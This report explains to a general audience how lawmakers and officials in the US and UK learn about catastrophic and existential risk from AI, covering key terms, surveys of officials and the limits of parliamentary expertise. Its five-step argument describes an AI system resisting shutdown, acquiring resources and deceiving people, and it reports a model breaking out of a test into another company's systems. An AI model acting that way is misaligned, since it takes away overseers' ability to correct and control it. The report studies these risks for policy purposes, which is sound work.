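# How lawmakers and ministries learn about catastrophic and existential risk from AI

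## What are lawmakers being asked to understand about AI risk?

Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies warn that advanced artificial intelligence could kill very large numbers of people or even cause human extinction. Since 2023, they have brought this warning to lawmakers in public hearings and private meetings. Most of these lawmakers are generalists with small staffs who are also responsible for matters such as hospitals and pensions. To understand the warning, they need to learn a few terms and follow an argument of about five steps. They also need to distinguish that argument from other concerns about AI, which often come up in the same hearing.

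### The terms

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or harms people on a very large scale without necessarily ending humanity. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Existential risk is broader than extinction because people might survive but permanently lose any real say over their future.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written to inform governments, uses the term only for cases in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, so a chatbot that insults a customer does not count. Loss of control is also not the same as extinction, because the amount of damage depends on what the system can access and what it does with that access.

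The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the UK's upper chamber, distinguishes two ways people could lose control of AI. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising proper oversight, perhaps because the system makes decisions too fast for them or because they trust it too readily. In active loss of control, the system undermines the people in charge. The extinction warnings mostly concern active loss of control.

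Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that count as frontier change from year to year. Bengio and colleagues define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. These distinctions matter when drafting laws because a rule about frontier models can apply to existing companies and products, while a rule about superintelligence has to describe something nobody has built. The UK government told the Lords in a January 2026 answer, reproduced by Westminster Brief, that people still dispute both the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it.

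### The argument in five steps

In his *Written Testimony* for a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described his subject as "the problem of control", meaning how people can keep power over machines that will one day be more powerful than they are.

1. Developers train modern AI systems; they do not write them line by line. The core of such a system is a network of simple connected units, and a number sets the strength of each connection. During training an algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts the numbers, again and again, until the output improves. Russell told the senators that the model behind ChatGPT had 175 billion of these numbers, which the training process had fitted to several hundred billion words of text. No engineer picked them. Older AI, as Russell described it, was closer to aeronautics: people designed the components, and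 could usually predict what a change would do.

2. Since nobody wrote the rules, nobody can simply read them back. An engineer can open the network and inspect every number in it and still not know why it gave a particular answer. This is what people mean when they call AI a "black box". Leticia García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes a guess by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that "maybe" 3% of the workings are now understood.

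3. Companies are giving these systems more to do on their own. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with little or no human oversight, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that the deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025 and that the agents' autonomy rose with it. Frontier developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI inside the company, safety tests included, so that human staff may struggle to check the oversight itself. An agent needs no robot body to have effects. Russell pointed out that AI systems could already send email, buy goods and services online and hire people to carry out tasks.

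4. Developers cannot yet guarantee what a system will aim at. Sometimes the target they train for is only a stand-in for what they want: the company wants a helpful assistant, but the training rewards a correct guess at the next word. Sometimes the target is sound and the system draws the wrong lesson from it. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The general name for a gap between what a system tends to do and what people intend is misalignment. In mature safety-critical industries a product often has to meet a reliability threshold that someone can state as a number. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet offer that kind of assurance about AI.

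5. A far more capable system with unintended aims might therefore escape correction. Nearly any goal is harder to reach once someone has switched the system off or rewritten the goal. A capable enough system could then, in Russell's account, head off human interference, acquire more resources and, if necessary, deceive people about its intentions, all in the service of whatever objective it has. It need not be conscious or hate anyone. Russell's comparison is with a chess player who loses to a better program: the player's problem is the program's competence.

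The points about training, opacity, growing autonomy and the lack of a guarantee describe how companies build AI now, while escape from human control is a conditional forecast. Developers cannot guarantee a system's aims, but this does not show that the aims will be bad, let alone that the system will succeed in acting on them against resistance. According to Bengio and colleagues, for an escape to happen the system must have the abilities to undermine control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree about each of these conditions, and some find the whole scenario implausible. Deployment is probably the easiest condition for legislators to understand, because they can ask ordinary questions about it, such as whether the system is connected to the power grid or the banks, has internet access, or may spend money or run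 code without asking.

### Misuse by people

People could also use AI to do harm on purpose, for instance to break into a hospital's computers or develop a pathogen. In such cases the system does what its user wants, unlike in unintended loss of control, where it does something nobody wanted. Bengio and colleagues classify the first risk as malicious use and the second as a malfunction. Their third category, systemic risks, covers the effects of widespread adoption, such as lost jobs.

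The remedies differ too. Casper and Mindermann recommend measures such as screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA to guard against biological misuse. To guard against loss of control, they want evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A law against making bioweapons lets authorities punish offenders and monitor a supply chain, but it does not address a system that resists correction by its own developer. Because both dangers could be catastrophic, a minister can accept that "AI could cause a catastrophe" while thinking only of misuse.

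The boundary is not perfectly clear, because a person might deliberately build or instruct an AI to evade control. At the end of his testimony, Russell said this problem would remain even if researchers learned to design safe systems, because bad actors could keep deploying unsafe ones.

### The sentence of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on AI and human extinction. Its signatories wanted the world to treat reducing that danger as "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies.

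The statement made news because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic also signed, so the heads of three leading AI companies had publicly linked their own product to extinction. Other signatories included Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, AI professors from Chinese universities, scholars of pandemics and nuclear technology, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

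The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had a modest purpose. Its preamble explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers hoped to "open up discussion" and let worried people learn how many others shared their concern. The preamble was more than twice as long as the statement, as the German broadcaster DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Brevity presumably helped such a mixed group agree. The one-sentence statement gives no mechanism, probability, date or remedy, so a signatory who feared engineered pandemics could endorse it as readily as one who feared loss of control.

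The list of people who signed the 2023 statement lends credibility to an adviser briefing politicians about AI risk. García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. An adviser who opens with "AI poses an extinction risk" can expect the reply "How so?", and then has to prove the claim without the standing to do so. García Martínez would instead quote the statement and hand over the list. Members would scan it, and García Martínez recalls one remarking, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." The natural next question is why these people are worried, and the adviser can then explain how developers train AI, using a line such as "AI is grown, not built" for the member to remember.

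Russell put the statement to similar use in the Senate, telling the subcommittee that all three witnesses that day had signed it. The statement still circulates. In a Lords debate of January 2026, part of which Westminster Brief carries, one speaker echoed its wording and argued that AI should be "the global priority". A former UK defence secretary, writing for the defence think tank RUSI on retiring from the Lords, likewise put superintelligent AI alongside nuclear war and cited leading scientists and company heads. Lawmakers can learn from the statement who is worried, but they have to find the reasons elsewhere.

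### Who can do what with the knowledge

Ordinary legislators cannot inspect an AI model, but they can vote and ask questions that a minister must answer in public. On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, asked in Parliament what the UK government was doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable" (Hansard, 2026). He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". A legislator needs a modest amount of knowledge to ask such a question, and rather more to notice that the answer deals only with misuse.

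Staffers who work for lawmakers or committees filter the information that lawmakers receive and often draft the questions they ask. If a staffer confuses two kinds of risk, the lawmaker may well repeat the mistake on the record.

Committees can call witnesses and later follow up on what they say. According to the House of Lords Library, Liz Kendall, the UK technology secretary, told the Commons science committee in December 2025 that AI safety needed legislation, though perhaps in specific areas rather than in "a big all-encompassing bill". A week later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said the committee would hold Kendall to account on that commitment.

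Ministers propose bills, set budgets and sign international declarations for their country. The Bletchley Declaration, which the UK and other governments signed in 2023, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A minister who signs such a declaration needs to understand at least the fourth and fifth steps of the argument to know what that phrase refers to.

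Officials do the detailed work for ministers. In the UK, they include staff at the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One of its teams designs ways to stop AI from undermining human control, and another funds research on alignment. These officials need technical depth that no minister will have time to acquire, and they need to be able to summarise it on one page.

### Four levels of knowledge

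"Knowing about AI risk" can mean at least four things. Awareness is having heard the claim that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Understanding is being able to explain the reasons for that claim. Judgement is having weighed how likely it is to be true. Readiness to act is knowing what one could do in one's role if one took the claim seriously.

People do not always reach these in order. After hearing about the risks, one parliamentarian told García Martínez's team that if a company's system were unacceptably dangerous, "the board will stop it". That is a judgement, but it rests on a belief about company boards and barely addresses the argument about AI.

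A Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the statement came out, is an example of awareness alone. Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired it, and Altman was a witness. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Blumenthal read out an earlier remark in which Altman called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, "which is really my biggest nightmare in the long term". Altman replied about jobs, and Christina Montgomery of IBM talked about jobs and retraining. Only Gary Marcus, a professor on the same panel, pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not yet said what was. When pressed, Altman spoke of "significant harm to the world" and did not mention extinction.

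Blumenthal could quote the claim, but the question gave no reason why a machine might threaten humanity's existence, and nobody in the exchange discussed how likely that was. Blumenthal had just proposed independent labs that would issue scorecards and "nutrition labels" for AI models. This measure was meant for chatbots that get facts wrong, and would do little about a system that resists being switched off. One exchange is weak evidence of what a senator knows, and by July Blumenthal's subcommittee had Russell's whole argument in writing.

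## How much do lawmakers and officials know about the risk now?

Since 2022, academics, pollsters and campaigners have tried to measure what groups of American and British officials know or think about AI. Most asked about AI in general, including how informed officials feel, whether they want regulation and what they expect to happen to jobs. One survey asked national security specialists for the odds of an AI catastrophe, but only about one in seven of them had ever worked in or for Congress.

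### How well informed officials feel

In May 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 108 UK MPs for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. YouGov matched the sample to the make-up of the House of Commons. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 23% of the MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. With so few respondents, that figure could be off by seven or eight points by chance.

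UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reported that only 6% of the same MPs thought existing regulators had the skills to handle AI. According to Verdict, 45% thought AI was developing too fast, but MPs who gave that answer might have been thinking of extinction or of lesser problems, such as students cheating in exams.

YouGov's more specific questions were about everyday uses of AI. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* reported that 57% of MPs were comfortable with AI filtering email for spam and fraud, while 46% were uncomfortable with AI deciding credit scores and insurance premiums. On AI that moderates harmful content, 38% were uncomfortable, 30% were comfortable and 32% had no view either way. These answers measure attitudes to products. The 23% is a self-rating, and of the four levels it is closest to understanding. But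 it covers AI's effects in general, and the MPs' ratings of themselves were not checked for accuracy.

The survey is also dated. YouGov finished it on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, so almost all the MPs surveyed answered before seeing the statement. The general election in July 2024 then replaced about half the House.

The best baseline for American politicians is a survey of local officials by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. It covered elected officials of counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls such officials for researchers, drew random samples and collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two waves.

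Across both survey waves, 52% of local officials disagreed that they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their position now, and 30% agreed. (The paper's results section gives 54% instead of 52%.) A majority (57%) also thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to learn about AI.

In 2022 and 2023, Hatz and colleagues also asked officials what effects they expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050. The officials were more hopeful about the country than about their own communities. For their communities, 48% expected fewer jobs and 17% expected more, while 41% expected lower incomes and 22% expected higher ones. For the country, 62% expected more innovation, and 38% expected AI to make the economy grow, while 24% expected it to shrink, 16% expected no effect and 22% did not know.

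Respondents answered "don't know" most often about war, with 26% unsure how AI would affect international conflicts and 24% unsure how it would affect the probability of war between great powers. The great-power question was the survey's closest to catastrophic risk, and 56% thought AI would make such a war more likely. The "don't know" rates need some caution because the paper is inconsistent about them. According to its methods section, respondents could not choose "don't know" for effects beyond their own community, which included both war questions.

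The questionnaire listed seventeen effects, but neither loss of control nor human extinction was among them, so an official could complete it without having heard of either. The question about feeling informed probably comes closest to measuring readiness to act, but it covered AI policy as a whole. For a township, that might mean deciding whether the police may use facial recognition.

Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Yet Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how officials expected AI to affect any of the seventeen things on the list.

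However, officials surveyed in 2023 were more negative about AI's overall effect up to 2100 than those surveyed in 2022. Negative answers rose from 35% to 55%, while positive answers fell from 37% to 22%. The question was also the outcome measure for an experiment within the survey, and the two waves reached different people, so the results don't show how many individuals changed their view. Hatz and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for state or federal politicians.

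### How familiar they seem to someone who briefs them

Self-ratings can be misleading because a person who has just discovered how complicated a subject is may feel less informed than one who has never looked into it. An outsider's impression avoids this problem but has others. García Martínez, the ControlAI adviser, estimated that 80 to 85% of the UK parliamentarians at the briefings were only "somewhat familiar" with AI, mostly through occasional use of a chatbot, for instance for help with a speech. By his account, very few were up to date on the risks.

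Just over a third of the 70-odd parliamentarians were MPs, a similar share sat in the Lords, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. García Martínez also held eight meetings with staffers alone and found them a little more familiar with AI than their employers, though few knew much about the wider debate. One staffer said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that even those were not very good.

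García Martínez's estimate comes from recollection, not a questionnaire, and the post does not define "somewhat familiar". The estimate also supports the case for García Martínez's own work as a campaigner. The sample could be skewed in either direction. García Martínez first approached parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI, which would raise the sample's familiarity, and later wrote to others without an introduction. Those who accepted may have done so because they knew little and wanted to ask basic questions.

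Still, the estimate is surprisingly close to the YouGov figure, although the two were produced two years apart by very different methods. Both put the share of British parliamentarians with a decent grasp of AI at roughly a fifth. The agreement may be partly luck, since one number is about AI's implications for society and the other is about AI itself. Neither measures how many parliamentarians had heard the extinction warning before García Martínez showed them the list of signatories.

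García Martínez gauged familiarity partly by chatbot use, which has become a less reliable measure as more policymakers use chatbots. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a Penta Group survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described congressional offices using chatbots to sort constituents' mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. A staffer for Representative Luna of Florida had pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record of the defence bill with the time-stamp still attached. "Most staff use it," Luna wrote. British MPs are more divided, and PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* found some who avoid AI altogether.

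Regular use probably corrects the impression that AI is only good for tasks like finding a chicken recipe. But a staffer can draft amendments with Claude every day without ever learning why the head of the company that makes it signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, or coming across the argument that developers cannot guarantee what goals such systems will pursue.

### What members of Congress say in public

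Members of Congress leave a large public record, so researchers can study their views on AI without their cooperation. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did this with language models for a few hundred dollars. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each current member's statements on AI and wrote notes with quotations. GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how concerned they were about existential risk, and how far competition with China drove their position.

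On the China scale, 0 meant that the member did not mention China or thought it irrelevant, 50 that China was one motive among others, and 100 that it was the only motive. For existential risk, GPT-4o had instructions to look for people who see AI as a danger to humanity and not just to the United States, because a senator who fears a Chinese lead in AI can sound very alarmed without worrying about loss of control.

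The post names 21 members of Congress who took AGI seriously. Seven of them, a third, appear to be on the list mainly because they fear losing an AI race to China, a concern that has little to do with extinction. Senator Blumenthal, who in May 2023 had guessed that Altman's great fear was unemployment, is listed as concerned about both AGI and safety. For 151 members, more than a quarter of the 535 seats in Congress, Claude found no substantial quotation about AI, and the author left them out of the charts.

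Some statements show much more than awareness of the risk. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, has spoken of exponential growth in AI's capabilities. Representative Don Beyer, who is taking a master's degree in machine learning, has brought up two common reassurances, that AGI is far away and that someone can always pull the plug, and said he is not comforted by people who don't take the risk seriously. He has at least considered the counterarguments, which is some evidence of judgement. For most of the other people listed, the evidence shows little more than awareness. The post says that its entry for Representative Jill Tokuda is based on very limited public statements.

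The scores are noisy, as the author acknowledges. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score, so it might give the same member 90 on one run and 30 on the next. The author's script therefore averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. This reduces the randomness of a single run, but it doesn't correct for a vague instruction or a speech that the search missed. The author checked many of the quotations and some of the scores by hand, and found the scores reasonable and invented quotations rare, but the post includes no error rate and no second set of scores from human readers.

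This makes the finer patterns doubtful. The author thought concern about existential risk was higher at both political extremes than in the middle. A commenter replied that most members are not moderates, so a chart would show more worried people at the two ends even if ideology made no difference. The author accepted this was possible. The author also reports that most of the members with the highest scores on existential risk were Democrats, but describes the same chart as looking "mostly like noise".

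The larger difficulty is that lawmakers' public statements don't always show what they believe. Another commenter, who had recently started working in politics, pointed out that a member can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, because every bill has flaws that can be given as the reason. In this commenter's experience, some of the members who understand and explain an issue best are also the most beholden to special interests.

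Counting public statements can also understate how many members are concerned. A member may worry privately but say nothing, for fear of sounding like science fiction or because AI falls outside the work of his or her committees. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had this kind of reticence in mind. The figure of 20 therefore covers only members who talk about AGI in public. Many more could be thinking about it, including some of the 151 members without quotations.

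### What odds officials give

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked people for their private opinions under a promise of confidentiality. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. They include former under secretaries, retired generals, diplomats and intelligence officials. Of those with government experience, 47% had served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 17% in Congress, as members, staff or employees of its support agencies.

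The institute did not try for a representative sample. It sent 350 invitations through professional networks, let participants suggest others, and offered $150 for completing the survey. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form. Funding came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. People who think AI risk is a waste of time were less likely to be invited and less likely to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions, though neither the recruitment nor the funding makes the answers dishonest.

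Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% put it at 10% or higher. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters near both ends, so relatively few respondents gave an answer close to the median.

Part of that spread may come from the wording. "Outside human control" could mean an agent that briefly escapes a test environment or the nearly irreversible loss of control that Bengio and colleagues have in mind. Answers to the other questions suggest that many respondents were not thinking of the end of the world. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and most gave a lower one. A majority put the probability of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. These officials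 evidently consider loss of control far more likely than extinction.

They also ranked threats to US security, and 72% put hostile misuse of AI, such as for biological or cyber weapons, among their top three, while 39% included people gradually handing decisions over to AI systems. So an official can think loss of control has a one-in-three chance of happening and still spend their time on misuse.

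The best-known result concerns how high a risk of catastrophe respondents thought society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Another 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept a risk of 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to set one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compared each person's limit with that person's estimate of the risk and found that 61% put the risk at or above their limit.

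That 61% is a share of only the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit and about nine put it in the same range, for a total of 34 out of 111 respondents. The report's foreword wrongly describes this as "a majority of respondents". The nine may even have thought the risk was slightly below their limit, since the answers were ranges. It is still uncomfortable that, among officials who answered both questions, more put the risk above their limit than below it. But nearly half of the sample could not or would not make the comparison.

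This is the only one of these surveys that measures judgement about the risk itself. It is a weaker measure of understanding because, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge, multiple-choice answers gave respondents little room to describe the causes and mechanisms behind a risk. A respondent could enter 33% after studying the alignment problem for years or after reading one newspaper article.

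Some respondents wrote comments, many of them scathing about their colleagues. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," and others complained that senior officials lack technical expertise. But one person thought leaders had focused too much on risk and held back innovation, and several considered AGI a useless idea for making policy. These are specialists' opinions of the people around them, like García Martínez's opinion of parliamentarians, and specialists in any field tend to think everyone else is behind.

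### What congressional aides want done

Congressional aides have answered several surveys on AI, all about policy. CNCT Capitol Pulse, which polls congressional staff, asked who should regulate AI. According to HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57% wanted a combination of federal and state rules, and 37% wanted federal rules only, the position President Trump was then promoting. State rules only and rules made by presidential order drew 3% each. Support for the combination was almost the same among Republican aides (57.5%) and Democratic aides (57%). The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid for AI* (2026), which publicised the result in February, puts the number of congressional aides at some 12,000 and their average age at 27.

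In another Capitol Pulse survey, 86% of aides said that government, not private industry, should be the first to regulate AI. The reporting gives no sample size for this result or the earlier one. HillFaith explains the 86% as the average of the Republican figure, 77%, and the Democratic one, 96%, but that average is the overall figure only if equal numbers from each party replied. The same article reports 88% among aides over 30 and 94% among younger ones. If those two groups make up the whole sample, the overall figure must be at least 88%. The large majority is probably real, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

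Neither question measures knowledge of catastrophic risk. An aide may want state regulation because of faked videos in an election, or because the member they work for dislikes Washington overriding state law. At most, the answers are evidence of readiness to act, since they show which institutions staff think should act, but not for what purpose.

Aides know what Congress is likely to pass, and they expect little on AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior staff, found that 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress (5% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans), while 43% expected a law to protect children online. The panel is small. An earlier round, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), had 85 respondents, all in posts such as chief of staff or legislative director.

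Small panels are normal in this field because busy staff rarely answer surveys. Researchers emailed more than 2,700 senior staffers for the Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) and got 138 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 5%. LegBranch's *Congressional Capacity Survey* had about the same response rate in 2017, with 441 responses from 8,485 people. When so few people respond, a survey that announces AI risk as its subject will tend to attract those who already care about it.

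### What these surveys have not measured

None of them asked a representative group of national legislators whether they had heard that AI might cause human extinction. Awareness is the easiest of the four levels to measure, but the closest thing to a figure for members of Congress comes from a language model's analysis of their press releases and interviews, and for members of the UK Parliament from a campaigner's memory of meetings.

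The evidence on understanding is weaker, because none of these studies tested it. A pollster could do so without technical questions, by asking a lawmaker to explain in a sentence or two why an AI system might resist being switched off, or by describing two incidents and asking which was misuse and which was loss of control. The surveys instead asked people to rate themselves, and such ratings tend to be least reliable among those who know least.

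No one asked lawmakers what they could do about the risk in their current positions, such as which committee could call a witness or which agency already has the power to inspect a model. Questions about who should regulate AI don't measure this knowledge, because a lawmaker can easily answer "the government" without knowing what the government would do.

The surveys also did not follow the same people over time. Hatz and colleagues polled two separate samples. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues stopped collecting answers on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems, the first of several such disclosures that summer. They therefore could not measure whether these incidents changed any official's mind. Because all of the respondents were American or British, the results cannot be generalized to the Bundestag,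 the Canadian House of Commons or the European Parliament, where the parties, staff and existing laws are different.

Cost and access do not fully explain these gaps, at least in Britain. Savanta's *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026) surveyed 100 MPs and 100 members of the devolved legislatures online in autumn 2025 about how citizens might take part in political decisions. It weighted each group by party, region, age, length of service and size of majority. A few questions about AI in a similar poll would provide better evidence of what British lawmakers know about extinction risk than all the studies above.

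## Where do parliaments get technical expertise of their own?

Few lawmakers employ anyone who works only on AI. If they want an explanation of it that doesn't come from a company or a campaigner, they can ask an aide to research it, call a research agency that serves the whole legislature, or host a technologist paid by someone else. In Washington, these sources have provided a good deal of information on data centres and health care but very little on catastrophic risk.

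### Inside a lawmaker's office

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes a fairly standard hierarchy in US congressional offices, ranked by influence. The chief of staff comes first. Next is the legislative director, who runs policy and oversees the legislative assistants, each of whom covers a set of topics. Below them are legislative correspondents, who mostly answer constituents' mail, and then interns and fellows. Orpheus, who worked for the Center for AI Safety, had 50 to 70 meetings with staffers about AI in May and June 2023, mostly with legislative assistants and correspondents. A warning given to staff at that level may have to go through two more people before it reaches the member.

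The ranks are only a guide, because each member runs their office their own way. A fellow whom the member trusts as the expert on a subject can have more influence on it than much more senior staff.

Congressional staffers who cover AI usually cover other topics too. *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the programme of a course that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI ran in August, has short biographies of 24 staffers. An adviser to Representative Sara Jacobs leads on AI and also on energy, the environment, agriculture, transport and infrastructure. An assistant to Senator Mark Kelly combines AI with space, banking, public safety, immigration and appropriations. Even the aide who leads on AI for Representative Jay Obernolte, chairman of the House's former AI task force, also handles national security and foreign affairs. Senator Mike Rounds, unusually,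 has an adviser just for AI. None of the 24 lists a degree in computer science, though several give no degree or don't name the subject. These staffers applied to spend three days learning about AI, so the average office probably has less expertise than theirs.

British offices are smaller. García Martínez found that MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures usually have two to four. Peers often have fewer, and some have none, so a peer who wants to understand AI may have to do all the reading alone.

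The rough time budget below illustrates this for a single topic, using invented hours for a US legislative assistant who covers six topics and works 50 hours a week.

| Task | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Meetings with constituents, lobbyists and advocates | 14 |
| Letters and email | 9 |
| Votes, hearings and speeches | 11 |
| Office meetings and whatever went wrong that morning | 6 |
| Reading and policy work | 10 |

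If the assistant divides ten hours of reading and policy work a week evenly among six topics, AI gets an hour and 40 minutes. That time is shared among several subjects, such as chatbots for children, data centres, chip exports and state laws. If catastrophic risk gets a fifth of it, that is 20 minutes a week. One of García Martínez's briefings took 45 minutes, which would use up more than two weeks of that time.

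The estimate for Britain is similar. An MP with four full-time staffers has about 150 hours of their time each week. Suppose constituents' cases, scheduling and the press take 120 of those hours, leaving 30 for everything Parliament debates. If 15 topics are under debate that week, AI gets two hours. Doubling any of these figures would still not leave enough time for anyone to become an expert. The staffers Orpheus met were eager to learn but said they had "100 priorities", and García Martínez's contacts also blamed a lack of time.

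### The office that Congress closed

Legislatures can make up for small office staffs by sharing experts among members. Congress did this in 1972 by creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise lawmakers on complex technologies. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes the procedure. A committee head would request a study, and the office's researchers would write it. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve the report. The committee then received the full version, and every member of Congress could get a summary. Some responses were quick, while others were long analyses that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years.

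The board made it hard for members to dismiss a report they disliked as the other party's work, because colleagues from their own party had approved it. That protection would be very useful on a subject like extinction from AI, where lawmakers may suspect an adviser of hype or science fiction.

In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment as part of Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government, and committees had to find technical advice elsewhere. One opinion piece at the time called this "Death by Congressional Ignorance". Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so reviving it would mainly take money.

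The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's dollars. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. In 2018, Graves and Kevin Kosar, now a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, argued for rebuilding a version of it. Graves thinks a new office would also have to work differently, because committees matter less in Congress than they did in the 1990s. An office that waits for requests from committee chairs would miss many of the members who now write AI bills.

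### What the remaining agencies have written

The Congressional Research Service is a pool of nonpartisan researchers whom any member or committee of Congress can consult. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), updated on 20 November, lists its reports, briefs and videos on AI in twelve groups. Eight titles mention data centres, and one report is about robocalls. No title mentions extinction, existential risk, superintelligence or loss of control.

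One brief on the list, whose title begins *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains Executive Order 14409, which deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Writing about that order, the Congressional Research Service notes an apparent shift in federal attention from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks. The other titles closest to the subject concern misuse, including one on biosecurity and two on AI agents in cyberattacks. The list also includes a legal note on antitrust law and companies that work together on safety.

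Titles are a crude test, because the list omits publications that discuss AI only briefly and the service also answers members in private. But the Congressional Research Service's general guide for legislators, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has the same gap. Its pages on the arguments for and against regulation contain one sentence on the problem of aligning AI with human goals, and the word "existential" appears there only in a quotation from a Stanford report. A staffer who read those pages would learn about bias, surveillance, lost jobs and the fear of falling behind China, but not why some people expect AI to escape control.

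The Congressional Research Service has asked for AI specialists to help it use AI in its own work, not to study the risks of AI. At a House hearing in June 2026, its director, Karen Donfried, requested $1.6 million a year for better models and five data scientists and developers (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met*, 2026). Over two years, its staff had tried six models on about 1,000 bills, and fewer than 3% of the summaries met their standards. Lawmakers at the hearing were "stunned". They learned something true about AI's mistakes, but AI changes a lot in two years, so the result is a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

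The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has come closest to replacing the OTA. In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100. GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)* describes the team as a mix of policy analysts, scientists and engineers who assess technologies and set out policy options. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full substitute for the OTA.

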